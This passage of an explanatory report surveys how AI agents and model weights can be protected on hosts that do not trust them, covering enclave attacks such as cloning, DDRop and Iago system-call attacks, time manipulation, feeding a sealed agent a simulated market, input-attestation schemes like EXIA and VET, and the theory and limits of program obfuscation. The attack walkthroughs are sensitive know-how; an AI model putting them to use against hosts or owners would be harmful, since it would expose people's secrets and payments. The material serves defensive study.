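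The blockchain protects only the operations that pass through it. The AI provider Phala's blockchain and the Secret Network both let users question an enclave directly, without recording the question on the chain. On Phala's blockchain, Wilde and colleagues ran two instances of one program with the same code and address. A host could choose which instance answered a user's question and return out-of-date information. A similar attack on the Secret Network used a second copy of a program with a different state.

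On the third network, Ten, enclaves enter a lottery that decides which one proposes the next batch of transactions. A host could start many enclaves to improve its chances, like the seller who runs 60 conversations. The researchers told all three networks about the flaws and suggested repairs.

Briongos and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, nevertheless list Phala among the applications that an outside party protects from cloning. Their count of 14 vulnerable applications may therefore be too low.

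The camera buyer can use temporary identities without a blockchain. Each time her agent starts, it generates a new key pair and keeps the private key only in memory. Her key server encrypts the secret limit with the public key of the first agent that passes attestation, sends it to that agent, and refuses all later requests. If the seller resets or clones the agent, the new instance does not have the limit. An accidental power cut would also end the negotiation, but she can buy a camera elsewhere. The seller still gets the three answers she allowed him from the start.

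### DDRop

All of these defences assume that an enclave's memory holds the latest data while the program runs. Server processors no longer check this, since Intel dropped the integrity tree that early versions of SGX used. The DDRop attack, which De Meulemeester and colleagues disclosed in September 2026, exploits the missing check by making a server's memory ignore a write, so the processor later reads the old data as if it were new.

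DDRop requires an attacker who controls the server's software and has brief physical access once to fit an interposer. The parts for each interposer cost $159 when built in batches of ten, including $40 for a small microcontroller but excluding development and assembly. The interposer runs at the memory's normal speed, whereas the equipment for TEE.fail had to slow the memory down. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the researchers call DDRop the first attack to alter the contents of DDR5 memory rather than only observe its traffic. Battering RAM's method of redirecting addresses is impractical on DDR5 because DDR5 sends its commands in a different format.

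DDRop uses DDR5's error checking instead. The interposer disturbs a write command so that it fails the memory module's parity check, a simple test for transmission errors. The module discards the command but can't report the error, because the interposer has cut the wire that would carry the report. The old encrypted data stays in memory and still decrypts correctly.

On Intel TDX, the researchers used DDRop to take over page tables, which translate a virtual machine's addresses into locations in physical memory. TDX encrypts these tables, and only Intel's trusted firmware may change them. When the firmware sets up a new table, it first fills the page with empty entries. DDRop drops those writes, so the page keeps data that the attacker planted there earlier, and the processor treats that data as a genuine table. The method works every time and lets the attacker's own virtual machine reach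 any address in the server's memory.

The attacker can use this access to put a victim's virtual machine into debug mode. The debug setting is a single bit in an encrypted record. The attacker doesn't have the victim's key, so whatever he writes there decrypts to random-looking bits. Each attempt has a 50 per cent chance of switching debug mode on, and at least one of five attempts would succeed about 97 per cent of the time. The hypervisor then copies the victim's memory in readable form and puts the original encrypted record back. The victim's machine keeps running, and its attestation reports do not change.

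A second attack forges the launch measurement. The attacker runs his own virtual machine, with any back door he likes. The virtual machine's records use its own key, so he can write exactly what he wants in them and replace its measurement with that of a trusted program. Intel's firmware then issues a valid report containing the false measurement. As with Mior, this would give the attacker the key to an AI developer's weights.

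TDX has two modes. Intel (2026) calls the default one logical integrity. The stronger mode, cryptographic integrity, adds the stored integrity values that Intel recommended as a defence against Battering RAM. These values depend on the encryption key, so the processor rejects data that the attacker writes into another virtual machine's records. This prevents the debug attack. It does not prevent the forged measurement, because the attacker's changes to his own virtual machine use the right key. De Meulemeester and colleagues list the forgery as working in both modes.

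The stronger mode also makes the server somewhat less reliable, because Intel keeps the integrity values in memory space otherwise used for correcting errors. For the developer with secret weights, this mode blocks only the attack that is less useful to the host, breaking into the developer's virtual machine. A host who can forge a measurement doesn't need to break in, because the key server will send him the key.

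DDRop also works against SGX on current servers and AMD's SEV-SNP, although the researchers demonstrated the forged reports only on TDX. It could threaten Nimble too, because the endorsers keep the ledger's latest entry in enclave memory. An attacker who managed to drop the write that updates this entry could leave an endorser with an old one, which it would then sign as the latest. Angel and colleagues excluded physical attacks, reasoning that customers who use enclaves in the cloud already accept that risk.

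Intel (2025) acknowledged that the security company Fortanix had already reported this weakness, a possible attack using an interposer that could replay old data. Intel considered such attacks out of scope and did not plan to list the problem in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

Intel advised customers to consider how well each machine is physically protected. A registry of known machines helps with that, but a technician in a listed data centre could install the board in a few minutes, and the server would still pass the location check.

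## Feeding false inputs to a sealed agent

Even if the seller's server has none of these hardware flaws, and the buyer's agent runs once, as written, on up-to-date memory, the agent still learns about the market only through that server. According to *AMD SEV-SNP*, a hypervisor that cannot read a confidential virtual machine still controls the devices that the virtual machine uses for input and output. The seller therefore decides what information reaches the agent, even though the enclave protects the agent's computation.

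### What passes through the host

| What the agent relies on | How the seller could deceive it |
|---|---|
| Contents of network messages | He answers in a rival shop's name and quotes €600 |
| Delivery of network messages | He passes on genuine quotes from the dearest shops and drops the rest |
| Timing of network messages | He holds back a rival's €410 offer until it has expired |
| Clock | He sets it back a day, so that an old price list looks current |
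| Files | He reports that the buyer's list of approved shops does not exist |
| Answers from the operating system | He offers the agent "free" memory that it is already using |
| Sensors | He plays a recording of an undamaged camera when the agent inspects the goods by video |
| All of these | He runs the agent in a simulated market where he has invented every shop |

Signatures and authenticated connections prevent some of these deceptions. If a rival shop signs its price list, the seller cannot change a price without invalidating the signature, but he can still drop the list or deliver it late.

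Sensors are harder to protect. *Ringmaster* (2026), a design for enclaves on Arm chips, notes that authenticating files and network data stops many attacks, but that programs should not blindly trust devices the host owns. It suggests a watermark might reveal tampering with data from LiDAR, a laser sensor that measures distances. A watermark would not help if the seller put a different camera in front of an untampered sensor.

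In a simulated market, the seller can stage a shortage of cameras and watch how the agent reacts. He can also keep the order the agent signs. The signature is genuine, so the bank will pay, even though all the information behind the order was false.

### False answers to system calls

A program uses system calls to ask its operating system to open files, allocate memory and tell the time. An SGX enclave has to pass many of these calls to the host's operating system. *Iago Attacks* (Checkoway and Shacham, 2013) showed that false answers to these calls are enough to make a protected program act against its owner's interests. The attacks are named after the villain of *Othello*, who ruins Othello by lying to him.

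One attack uses a harmless-looking call that returns a process's number. The Apache web server starts several copies of itself, called child processes, which inherit the same random seed. Each child mixes its process number and the time into the seed so that its random values differ from the others'. A malicious operating system can record a customer's encrypted messages to one child, then give another child the same process number and time. The second child produces the same random values, so it accepts the recorded messages as a new connection when the operating system replays them. Repeating this could charge a customer several times for one payment.

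Another attack lets the operating system take over the program completely. When the program asks for a new block of memory, the operating system returns an address inside the program's own stack. The program then stores incoming data there, overwriting its return addresses with values the attacker chose. Checkoway and Shacham could take over even a four-line program that only requested 100 bytes of memory. *TrustShadow* (2017) prevents this by comparing each address the operating system returns with the memory already in use, and stopping the program if they overlap.

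In *Emilia*, Cui, Zhao and Lie (2021) searched for such flaws in 17 popular programs by replacing the operating system's answers with unusual values and looking for crashes. They found 51 flaws and concluded that simple checks requiring no record of earlier calls could stop 82.4 per cent of them. Most of the six protective layers and SGX applications they examined missed some or all of these flaws. The count covers only answers that corrupt memory, so it excludes false times and reused process numbers.

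Simple checks can reject impossible answers but not plausible false ones. *Securing Access to Untrusted Services From TEEs with GateKeeper* (2022) gives the example of a program that asks for a link, a second name for an existing file, and a malicious operating system that creates a separate file instead. Checking the contents does not reveal the substitution, because the operating system returns the right contents. *BesFS* (2018) likewise found that encrypting and authenticating files was not enough.

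A confidential virtual machine contains its own operating system, which answers the program's calls. But that operating system relies on the hypervisor for information about the hardware, and Intel lists malicious values for processor and device settings among the threats to Linux inside TDX. The host also supplies ACPI tables, which describe the machine's hardware and can contain small programs for the operating system to run. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) recounts an attack that used these tables to insert the host's code into a confidential virtual machine's kernel. The launch measurement did not cover the tables, so an attestation report would not have shown the change.

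### Trusted time

Software cannot recognise a false time by its form. *SoK* (2025) notes a simpler trick, in which the operating system delays answers from Intel's trusted-time function for SGX. Intel has discouraged developers from using that function since 2020. TDX and SEV-SNP can stop the hypervisor from secretly changing a processor counter that ticks at a steady rate. The counter measures elapsed time but does not give the date, so the agent has to ask a time server for the date over the seller's network.

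Computers usually do this with the Network Time Protocol. The agent notes when it sends its request (*T*1) and when the reply arrives (*T*4). The server reports when it received the request (*T*2) and when it answered (*T*3). The agent then estimates the correction to its own clock as

*θ* = ((*T*2 − *T*1) + (*T*3 − *T*4)) / 2

The formula for correcting the agent's clock assumes that messages take equally long in both directions. Suppose the clock is right and each message takes 15 milliseconds. If the seller delays the reply by 100 milliseconds, the formula gives (15 − 115) / 2 = −50, and the agent sets its clock back by 50 milliseconds. Signing the messages does not help, because the seller has not changed them. The error cannot exceed half the round trip, so an agent with a reliable counter can limit the error by rejecting slow replies.

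Short delays do more damage when an enclave uses the replies to set its clock's speed. *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne, 2025) describes attacks on Triad, a system in which several SGX enclaves keep time together. In the paper's implementation, each enclave asks a time server to answer some requests at once and others after one second, then compares the number of ticks it counted for each. Delaying the one-second answers by 100 milliseconds made the enclave's clock lose 91 milliseconds every second, or more than two hours a day. Delaying the immediate answers instead made it gain 113 milliseconds a second. Triad's enclaves adopt the latest time that any of them reports, so one fast clock made the others jump ahead.

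In *TriHaRd* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2025), each enclave sets its clock from the time server over a longer period. The enclaves compare clocks every couple of seconds but never reset one to match another. An enclave can give out the time only while enough of the others agree with it. In a test with one malicious host among three, the attacked clock stayed within 130 microseconds of the correct time, though it was available only 60 per cent of the time.

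The scheme needs a majority of honest hosts, so it fails if the seller owns all the machines. The buyer can put an expiry date on the agent's authority to buy and have the bank enforce it, so that her deadline doesn't depend on the agent's clock.

### External-Input Attestation

The buyer could also demand a record of everything her agent received. *EXIA* (Huang, Kao and colleagues, February 2026) presents a way to produce one. Its External-Input Attestation supplements the launch measurement with a hash of every later input.

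A small monitor runs inside the enclave with more privileges than the application. When the host passes in an input, the monitor copies it to memory that the host cannot change, hashes it, and only then lets the application read it. The monitor adds each hash to a chain:

*E*(*i*) = H(*E*(*i* − 1) ‖ H(*input i*))

Here H is the hash function and *E*(*i*) is the value after input number *i*. Each value depends on the one before it, so the chain records the order of the inputs as well as their contents. If the host swaps an offer of €440 with an offer of €420, the final value changes. The monitor also flags each input as new. The application clears the flag after reading the input, which stops the host from running the application twice on the same input.

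The user computes the same hash chain from the inputs she sent. If her final value differs from the enclave's, the host has changed, added, dropped, repeated or reordered inputs. The monitor hashes each input before the application can act on it, so malicious data that takes over the application cannot erase the evidence.

On an AMD server, training two small image-recognition models took 0.4 to 5.9 per cent longer with the method, and using them took 0.5 to 18.3 per cent longer. The slowdown was greatest for small batches. Training a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights took 0.47 per cent longer on Penglai, a research enclave that Huang and colleagues ran in an emulator.

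These models are tiny by current standards. Hashing four kilobytes took 1.51 milliseconds on the AMD server. At that speed, the seven-billion-weight model discussed earlier would take almost an hour and a half to load. Huang and colleagues suggest faster hashing hardware and hashing in parallel with the application's work.

A more basic limitation is that the verifier has to know what the inputs should have been. She can know this for public training data or prompts she wrote herself, but the camera buyer does not know what other shops told her agent. If the seller falsely tells the agent that every rival charges €600, the monitor accurately records that input, and a valid report proves only that the agent received it.

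The record could still help her in a dispute. If the seller has to hand over the inputs, the chain shows whether his list of them is complete, and she can ask the rivals what they really charged. But the chain has no entry for a genuine quote that he dropped.

### VET and notarised connections

Another approach is to prove where each input came from. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) covers agents whose host runs a small coordinating program that calls a language model and other services over the internet. It reports that developers have already impersonated their own agents for financial gain. Its framework, Verifiable Execution Traces (VET), lets an outsider check an agent's output without trusting the host.

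Each agent has an Agent Identity Document, which lists its model, its tools, their internet addresses and the method for verifying each one. The document also contains hashes of the rules for composing requests and extracting answers from the replies. A hash of the whole document is the agent's identity, so a host who switches to a cheaper model can no longer pass off that model's output as the original agent's.

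For each output, the host supplies an execution trace, which records step by step what the model wrote, which tools it called and what they returned. The verifier checks a proof for each step and confirms that the steps fit together. For example, the price in the model's prompt must match the price that the tool returned. Grigor and colleagues prove that the whole trace is sound if every component's proof is sound, so a weak proof for one component can undermine the whole trace.

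An ordinary recording of a TLS connection cannot serve as such a proof, because the client and the server share the keys that authenticate their messages. A host acting as the client could write a false reply and authenticate it himself. With notarised TLS, the host must run the client's side of the connection jointly with an independent server, called a notary. Neither can complete the connection alone, and only the host can read the messages. At the end, the notary signs a commitment to the transcript, a value that fixes its contents without revealing them. The host can then show the verifier the model's reply while hiding the password for his account with the model's provider.

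An enclave proxy is simpler and faster than notarised TLS. The host sends a request to a program in an enclave, and the program forwards it to the service and signs a record of the exchange. But anyone who breaks the enclave can read the traffic, so Grigor and colleagues recommend proxies for public data such as prices, and notarised TLS for secrets.

They measured both with messages of a fixed size:

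| Model | Direct call | Enclave proxy | Notarised TLS, 1st message | Notarised TLS, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 s | 1.05 times as long | 1.51 times | 3.35 times |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 1.09 times | 1.37 times | 3.67 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 s | 1.02 times | 1.16 times | 1.93 times |
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 s | 1.00 times | 1.77 times | 7.89 times |
| Mistral 8B | 0.90 s | 1.18 times | 1.77 times | 6.70 times |

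In short conversations, notarised calls take less than three times as long as direct ones, which Grigor and colleagues describe as typical. By the 32nd message, only Sonnet was still below that ratio. Each request sends the whole conversation again, so the notarised connection needs more capacity with every message. Summarising older messages would limit this increase. The delay depends on the length of the text, not the size of the model, so these figures should be a fair guide to newer models too.

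VeriTrade, a trading agent built to test the framework, fetches prices from CoinGecko and market sentiment from Polymarket through an enclave proxy, asks Claude Haiku 4.5 for a decision over notarised TLS, and trades on an exchange called CoW Swap. Anyone can check the trace that accompanies each decision. Decisions took 5.8 seconds on average, or 4.2 seconds when the model's traffic also went through a proxy, and both are fast enough for occasional trades.

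The host can still suppress, delay or reorder such an agent's outputs, and he can present an old trace as new because VET does not guarantee freshness. VeriTrade's host could ask for a decision every minute and publish only those that suited his own investments, each with a valid trace. Grigor and colleagues suggest adding cryptographic timestamps or public random values. They regard checking individual outputs as a first step and leave an agent that is truly independent of its host to future work.

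VET also assumes that the notary and the services are honest. A trace can prove that a price came from CoinGecko's server and a reply from the model provider's, but not that the price was right or which model produced the reply. Proofs of the inference itself are still far too slow for large models. VET doesn't hide the agent from its host either, and the host can read the prompts. If the camera seller ran the coordinating program, the bank could check his traces, but the buyer would still need an enclave to hide the €500 limit from him.

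### What an agent can infer about its surroundings

The buyer can make deception harder by building the public keys of ten shops into her agent before launch, so that the measurement covers them. The agent sends each shop a random challenge and accepts a quote only if the shop has signed it together with the challenge. The seller then cannot invent a quote or reuse an old one, but he can choose which genuine quotes arrive. Suppose the shops charge €400, €410 and so on up to €490. If the agent decides after any three replies, he can deliver only the quotes for €470, €480 and €490. If the agent must hear from all ten shops, the most he can do is prevent the purchase by withholding a quote, but a fault at any one shop would also prevent it.

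Using several independent sources also protects the agent from a shop or price service that lies, but not from selective delivery, because all the messages cross the seller's network. A second internet connection would help only if the seller could not control it, but he can unplug any cable in his back room.

Trusted time lets the agent rule out a market made only of old recordings. If a time server signs the agent's challenge and the reply arrives within 50 milliseconds, someone with the server's key must have answered just then. The seller could still forward the challenge to the real time server and invent everything unsigned, such as the video of the camera.

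A host who controls every channel and holds the necessary keys can still run a complete simulation despite these measures. With the shops' keys, he can sign false quotes that pass every check, and with the time server's key he can sign any date. A protected counter only forces him to run the simulation at normal speed. An agent's decisions depend on its program, its secrets, its random numbers and the messages it receives. If the same messages arrive at the same intervals as in a real market, the agent cannot distinguish the simulation from the market by any test, just as a restarted agent cannot tell a restored disk from the latest one.

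A host who controls or deceives one certificate authority could impersonate every shop without stealing any shop's key, because software that relies on ordinary web certificates accepts them from many authorities. The agent's owner can prevent this by building the shops' keys into the agent, but the agent then depends on the owner having chosen the right keys.

A convincing simulation is therefore harder to produce when more separate organisations hold the keys. It makes no sense for the seller to steal ten shops' keys to gain €80 on a camera. But a government might obtain all ten with a single order if the shops were in its own country, so an owner who fears a government is safer choosing sources in several countries.

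## Hiding code by obfuscation

An enclave protects a program only while its hardware works as intended, and attackers have defeated that hardware with a $50 circuit board. With obfuscation, the owner instead rewrites her program so that it gives the same answers but nobody can work out how it reaches them. The host can then run the rewritten program on any computer, without special hardware.

In 1998 Hohl proposed a time-limited black box, which would protect a mobile agent temporarily rather than permanently. He wanted to restructure the agent without changing what it did, so that a host would need a certain time to find anything useful in it. After that time the agent and some of its data would expire, and it could no longer deal with other computers. If the seller needs a day to find the €500 limit and the agent expires after an hour, the seller learns the limit too late to use it.

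It is hard to be sure that an attacker would need a day to recover the hidden code. An experiment can show how long one attacker took, but a guarantee has to cover every method of attack, including those not yet invented. Mathematicians can rarely prove that solving a problem must take at least a given amount of time. Cryptographers instead prove that anyone who breaks a scheme could also solve a problem that many people have tried and failed to solve. There is no such proof for renaming variables and scrambling the order of instructions.

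Attackers' tools also improve. Elastic (2026), a security company, reports that language models can now undo some ordinary obfuscation techniques in a reasonable time, though it expects the makers of obfuscation software to adapt. Estimates of how long obfuscation will hold may now be far too long if they are based on the speed of human experts. Even if obfuscation reliably held for a known period, it would do little for an AI developer, because a model's weights would still be valuable afterwards.

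### Virtual black boxes

A better definition would not depend on how fast one attacker works. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010; first appeared in 2001) compares the host with someone who can only send inputs to the program and read its outputs. An obfuscated program is a virtual black box if the host can learn nothing from its code that the other person could not learn from the outputs.

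In the formal definition, *A* is any efficient attacker who reads the obfuscated code *O*(*P*) and answers a yes-or-no question about the original program *P*. For every *A* there must be an efficient simulator *S* that does about equally well when it knows only the size of *P* and can only query it:

|Pr[*A*(*O*(*P*)) = yes] − Pr[*S*^*P* = yes]| ≤ *ε*

Here *ε* is negligible, meaning it shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial as the program grows. The obfuscated program must also compute the same function as the original and be at most polynomially larger and slower.

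The definition covers only yes-or-no questions because a broader one would fail for any function that is hard to learn from queries. A host can always output the obfuscated program, which is a working copy of the function, but someone limited to queries can't produce one.

In 1976 Diffie and Hellman suggested that an obfuscator of this kind, which they called a "one-way compiler", might provide public-key encryption. It would scramble a program that encrypts with a secret key so that anyone could run the program but nobody could extract a way to decrypt. With such an obfuscator, the camera buyer could also put her signing key inside her agent and send the agent to the seller without an enclave.

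### Why no obfuscator works for every program

Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can turn every program into a virtual black box. Block (2026), in *CS 594*, a set of university lecture slides, gives a short version of the proof. Choose three random strings *a*, *b* and *c*, each *n* bits long, and write a program *P* with these rules:

- On input *a*, return *b*.
- On any input *x* that is itself a program for which *x*(*a*) = *b*, return *c*.
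- On any other input, return nothing.

Someone who can only query *P* has to guess. Each query has about a 1 in 2^*n* chance of being *a*, and about the same chance of being a program that returns *b* on *a*. After *q* queries, the chance of having received any answer is at most 2*q*/2^*n*. With 128-bit strings and a billion billion queries, that is less than 1 in 10^20.

The host has the obfuscated program *P*′ and can feed it to itself. *P*′ behaves exactly like *P*, so *P*′(*a*) = *b*. *P*′ therefore satisfies the second rule, and *P*′(*P*′) = *c*. The host gets *c* in one run without understanding the code. This works because code, unlike a list of answers to queries, is a short, complete description of a function that he can use as the input to another program.

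The proof needs a further step for circuits, the fixed networks of logic gates that cryptographers usually study. A circuit takes inputs of one length, and an obfuscated circuit may be too long to fit into its own input. Block solves this with fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a machine compute on data it cannot read. The new circuit returns an encryption of *a* on input 0, *b* on input *a*, and *c* on any input that decrypts to *b*. The host runs the obfuscated circuit on 0 to get the encrypted *a*, then runs the circuit on that under encryption to get an encryption of *b*. He enters this into the circuit and receives *c* without seeing *a* or *b*.

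Barak and colleagues needed a weaker assumption, that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. They also showed that any efficient obfuscator would provide one-way functions, so their proof rules out efficient obfuscators without any unproved assumption. If one-way functions exist, the result also holds when the obfuscator has unlimited computing time or when the obfuscated program is allowed an occasional wrong answer.

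The same methods produce digital signature schemes that are secure in ordinary use, but whose private key anyone can compute from the code of any program that signs with it. If an agent held such a key, no obfuscator could hide it from the host.

### What the proof means for a neural network

The proof leaves open the possibility of obfuscating a language model. Barak and colleagues call their example "somewhat contrived", since they designed the program to output a secret when given its own code as input. There is no reason to expect ordinary training to produce a model that does this.

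Some simple programs do have virtual black boxes. A program that accepts a single password can store a hash of the password and compare it with the hash of each input. *On Best-Possible Obfuscation* (Goldwasser and Rothblum, 2007) reviews several proofs that such a program hides its secret, each with its own assumptions.

But the impossibility result also applies to neural networks, because someone could build one that no obfuscator can protect. Assuming, for instance, that factoring large numbers is hard, Barak and colleagues could build their counterexample from a few layers of threshold gates, each of which adds up its inputs and switches on if the total is high enough, much like an artificial neuron. An owner who wanted a virtual black box would need a proof that covers her own model, which would not be easy to find because trained models are poorly understood.

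### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). An obfuscator achieves iO if, for any two circuits of the same size that give the same output on every input, no efficient attacker can tell which one the obfuscator started from.

Suppose the buyer's agent deals only in whole euros. Her program could use either of two equivalent tests: whether the price is at most 500, or whether it is less than 501. iO hides which test she wrote, but it isn't guaranteed to hide the limit.

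Block uses a hypothetical case to show how weak the definition is. If P equalled NP, every problem whose solutions are easy to check would also be easy to solve. An obfuscator could then find the smallest circuit that behaves like the original, breaking ties alphabetically. It would turn all equivalent circuits into the same one, and so satisfy the definition perfectly, even though that circuit might be quite easy to read.

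Goldwasser and Rothblum gave a more intuitive definition of the guarantee behind indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). They call an obfuscation best-possible if it leaks no more than any other program of similar size that computes the same function. They proved that this is equivalent to iO for efficient obfuscators.

iO hides at least as much as any other obfuscator, provided the original program is first padded with useless gates to the length of the other obfuscator's output. The padded program and that output then have the same length and behave identically, so iO makes them indistinguishable. Running iO on the other obfuscator's output reveals nothing new, because the host could have done that himself, so running iO on the padded program reveals no more than that output does.

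Applied to a language model, iO would hide anything that differs between equivalent versions of the model, such as the order of its neurons. It would hide useful information about the weights only if some program of similar size with the same behaviour also hides it, and the model's owner cannot know whether such a program exists. Goldwasser and Rothblum acknowledge that their definition gives no absolute guarantee about what stays secret.

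Cryptographers get more security from iO by designing programs around it. Block's slides combine it with a special kind of pseudorandom function to build digital signatures. In proofs of this type, the designer compares the real program with an equivalent one that lacks the critical part of the key. If an attacker cannot tell them apart, the real program does not reveal that part either. A developer cannot easily do this with trained weights.

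*Talk at DEPCON, Ethereum 10th Anniversary Event in Tokyo* (Suegami, 2025) contrasts iO with ideal obfuscation, which reveals only a program's inputs and outputs. The security proof for ideal obfuscation treats a hash function as an idealised random box. Anyone who builds the scheme has to use a real hash function, which is an ordinary program, so the impossibility proof applies again. The owner then has to hope that her program is not one of those for which the obfuscation fails.

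### Jain, Lin and Sahai's construction

The first proposals for obfuscating any circuit produced enormous programs. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) reports that in one line of work, the obfuscated version of a formula of size *s* grew roughly as *s*^10.92, which researchers later reduced to *s*^5. Even at *s*^5, a formula of size 1,000 would grow to about 10^15. These early schemes also had no security proof based on well-studied problems.

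Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai published the first construction with such a proof in 2021. It relied on four assumptions, which later work reduced to three, according to *Lattice-Based Post-quantum iO from Circular Security with Random Opening Assumption* (Hsieh, Jain and Lin, 2025).

| Assumption | What an attacker should be unable to do |
|---|---|
| Decisional Linear, in groups with a bilinear map | Distinguish the sum of two numbers from a random number when all of them appear only as exponents |
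| Learning parity with noise over large fields | Distinguish random numbers from the answers to many linear equations in a secret, with a small share of the answers corrupted |
| Constant-local pseudorandom generators, or a sparse version of learning parity with noise | For the generators, distinguish a random string from one in which each bit depends on only a few bits of a shorter seed |

The construction uses functional encryption as an intermediate step. In functional encryption, a key for a circuit *C* lets its holder compute *C*(*x*) from an encryption of *x* and learn nothing else about *x*. An obfuscated program also has to accept inputs that the host chooses. The standard conversion from functional encryption to obfuscation adds these inputs one bit at a time. Each decryption produces a new encryption that includes one more bit, so the host has to run the encryption algorithm inside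 the decryption algorithm at every step, which makes the conversion very slow.

The construction's other weakness is its use of bilinear maps, which a large quantum computer could break. Owners who need to keep a secret for decades would want a different construction.

### Lattice candidates and their breaks

Many cryptographers hope to build quantum-resistant iO from learning with errors (LWE), a lattice problem that underlies much of modern encryption. The attacker gets a matrix *A* and a vector

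*b* = *A*·*s* + *e* (mod *q*)

where *s* is secret and *e* consists of small random errors. Without the errors, ordinary algebra would recover *s* from enough equations. With them, it appears hard even to distinguish *b* from random numbers.

Nobody has yet built iO from LWE alone. The host must be able to read the program's outputs, so the obfuscated program has to contain hints that unlock the encrypted results. The lattice-based constructions proposed so far have needed new assumptions that these hints reveal nothing beyond those results. Hsieh and colleagues reviewed how those assumptions fared.

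| Assumption | Weak point | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Circular shielded randomness | The hints | Counterexample |
| Homomorphic pseudorandom LWE samples | Leaked information about the errors | Counterexample |
| Subspace flooding | The hints | Attack |
| Private-coin evasive LWE | Leaked information about the errors | Counterexample |
| Circular security with random opening | None known in 2025 | Unbroken in 2025 |

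An attack breaks the assumption itself. A counterexample breaks one particular way of filling in its details, which may leave other ways safe.

Hsieh and colleagues proposed the last assumption in the table. Its hints look random on their own and satisfy an exact equation. Earlier hints often satisfied only an approximate equation, and the difference between its two sides leaked information about the errors. The new hints block the known lines of attack, but the assumption is new, and the four before it also looked plausible to the people who proposed them.

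A pseudorandom function uses a secret key to give random-looking answers. *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete* (Branco, Jain and Srinivasan, 2025) shows that a suitable obfuscator for these functions, together with a strong form of LWE, would be enough to obfuscate any circuit. Designers can therefore concentrate on one simple kind of program. They still have to find a safe way to obfuscate it, and recent attempts relied on private-coin evasive LWE.

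### Diamond iO

*Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) replaces the repeated encryption in the standard conversion with matrix multiplication, in an attempt to make obfuscation practical. The obfuscated program contains two matrices for each bit of input, one for 0 and one for 1, and the host multiplies together the ones that match the input. This way, 128 matrices cover all 2^64 possible 64-bit inputs.

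Suegami and colleagues estimate that their conversion is at least 2^118 times faster than the earlier one. The speed-up applies only to the conversion, which now takes less than 10^−31 per cent of the estimated running time. Decrypting the functional encryption takes most of the rest, and they still describe iO as "far from practical".

Diamond iO's security proof needs LWE, private-coin evasive LWE and a new assumption called all-product LWE. In *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop*, Suegami (2025) argues that an extra rounding step, or an honestly designed pseudorandom function, would prevent the recent attacks on evasive LWE. That is plausible, since those attacks depend on details the designer controls, but an AI system's owner would still be relying on private-coin evasive LWE and all-product LWE, which researchers are still testing.

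Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, a newsletter about an interview with members of the project, reports that obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take more than six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. If the circuit's input is 4 bits long, it has only 16 possible inputs. If it also answers only yes or no, a two-byte table of its answers could replace it and would reveal only what the host could learn from 16 queries.

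The code that Suegami described in mid-2025 also left out much of the design. It hid a single key instead of a whole circuit, could do only linear operations on encrypted data, and lacked the hashing step that turns obfuscation of pseudorandom functions into full iO. Suegami warned that its parameters might be too optimistic for security, and the team had found that its first pseudorandom function could not be proved secure.

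PSE's *Machina iO*, the Ethereum Foundation roadmap for the project, set a target of 64-bit inputs for the third quarter of 2026. A table covering every 64-bit input would need about 18 billion billion entries, so this would be the first input size at which obfuscation had a real use. The roadmap was 10 per cent complete in May 2026. The remaining work included a component marked as critical, a pseudorandom function that runs without exposing its key or output.

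Even a 64-bit input would hold only four of Llama2 7B's tokens, because each of its 32,000 possible tokens takes 15 bits to identify. A prompt of 1,000 tokens takes 15,000 bits. The model also performs about seven billion multiplications for each token, which would require trillions of logic gates. According to Unchained's *Vitalik Buterin Calls Obfuscation the Final Boss of Cryptography*, Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, described the running time of iO as "literally galactic". He wrote that some schemes, with cautious settings, would run for longer than the lifetime of the universe. He compared the field to short zero-knowledge proofs around 2010, before they became practical.

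An owner might not have to obfuscate the whole model. *Scalable Private World Computer via Root iO* (Suegami and Bottazzi, 2025) proposes a single obfuscated circuit that could serve many applications on a blockchain. The large computation would run on encrypted data, and the obfuscated circuit would decrypt the result only after checking a proof that the computation was correct. If a model's owner used this design, the obfuscated circuit would not have to grow with the model, but the host would have to run the entire model under encryption and prove that he had done so correctly. Suegami and Bottazzi list practical verification of encrypted computation among the pieces still missing.

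### The results of October and November 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. The assumptions behind iO are not stated in terms of 3-SAT, but an attacker can translate the search for a secret key into a 3-SAT problem, so a faster 3-SAT algorithm could help the attacker.

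The refutation alone does not contradict those assumptions. It shows that 3-SAT with *n* variables can be solved in 2^o(*n*) steps, where the exponent grows more slowly than *n*. Proofs of iO typically assume that the problems they rely on withstand attackers who run for fewer steps, such as 2^√*n*. With a million variables, an algorithm that takes 2^(*n*/log *n*) steps would disprove the hypothesis but still need about 2^50,000 steps, while an attacker limited to 2^√*n* steps could run for only 2^1,000.

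The quantum algorithms that Anthropic published in November are more directly relevant, because they solve lattice problems that cryptographers had believed to be hard. The security firm Trail of Bits says the improvement appears for extremely large inputs and gives no practical attack on the encryption now in use. That is less reassuring for obfuscation, because the case for its security consists largely of proofs about how difficulty grows with input size.

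The new algorithms matter little for Jain, Lin and Sahai's construction, since a quantum computer could already break it. They matter more for the lattice candidates, which are built mainly to resist quantum computers. Woo's scheme in *Lattice-based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE* should be re-examined, since NTRU is a lattice problem with extra structure. Trail of Bits recommends no immediate action for users of FN-DSA, a signature standard that also uses NTRU lattices. This suggests that NTRU faces no practical attack at present, but it doesn't show whether the new algorithms weaken the assumptions behind obfuscation.

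### Copying a model through its answers

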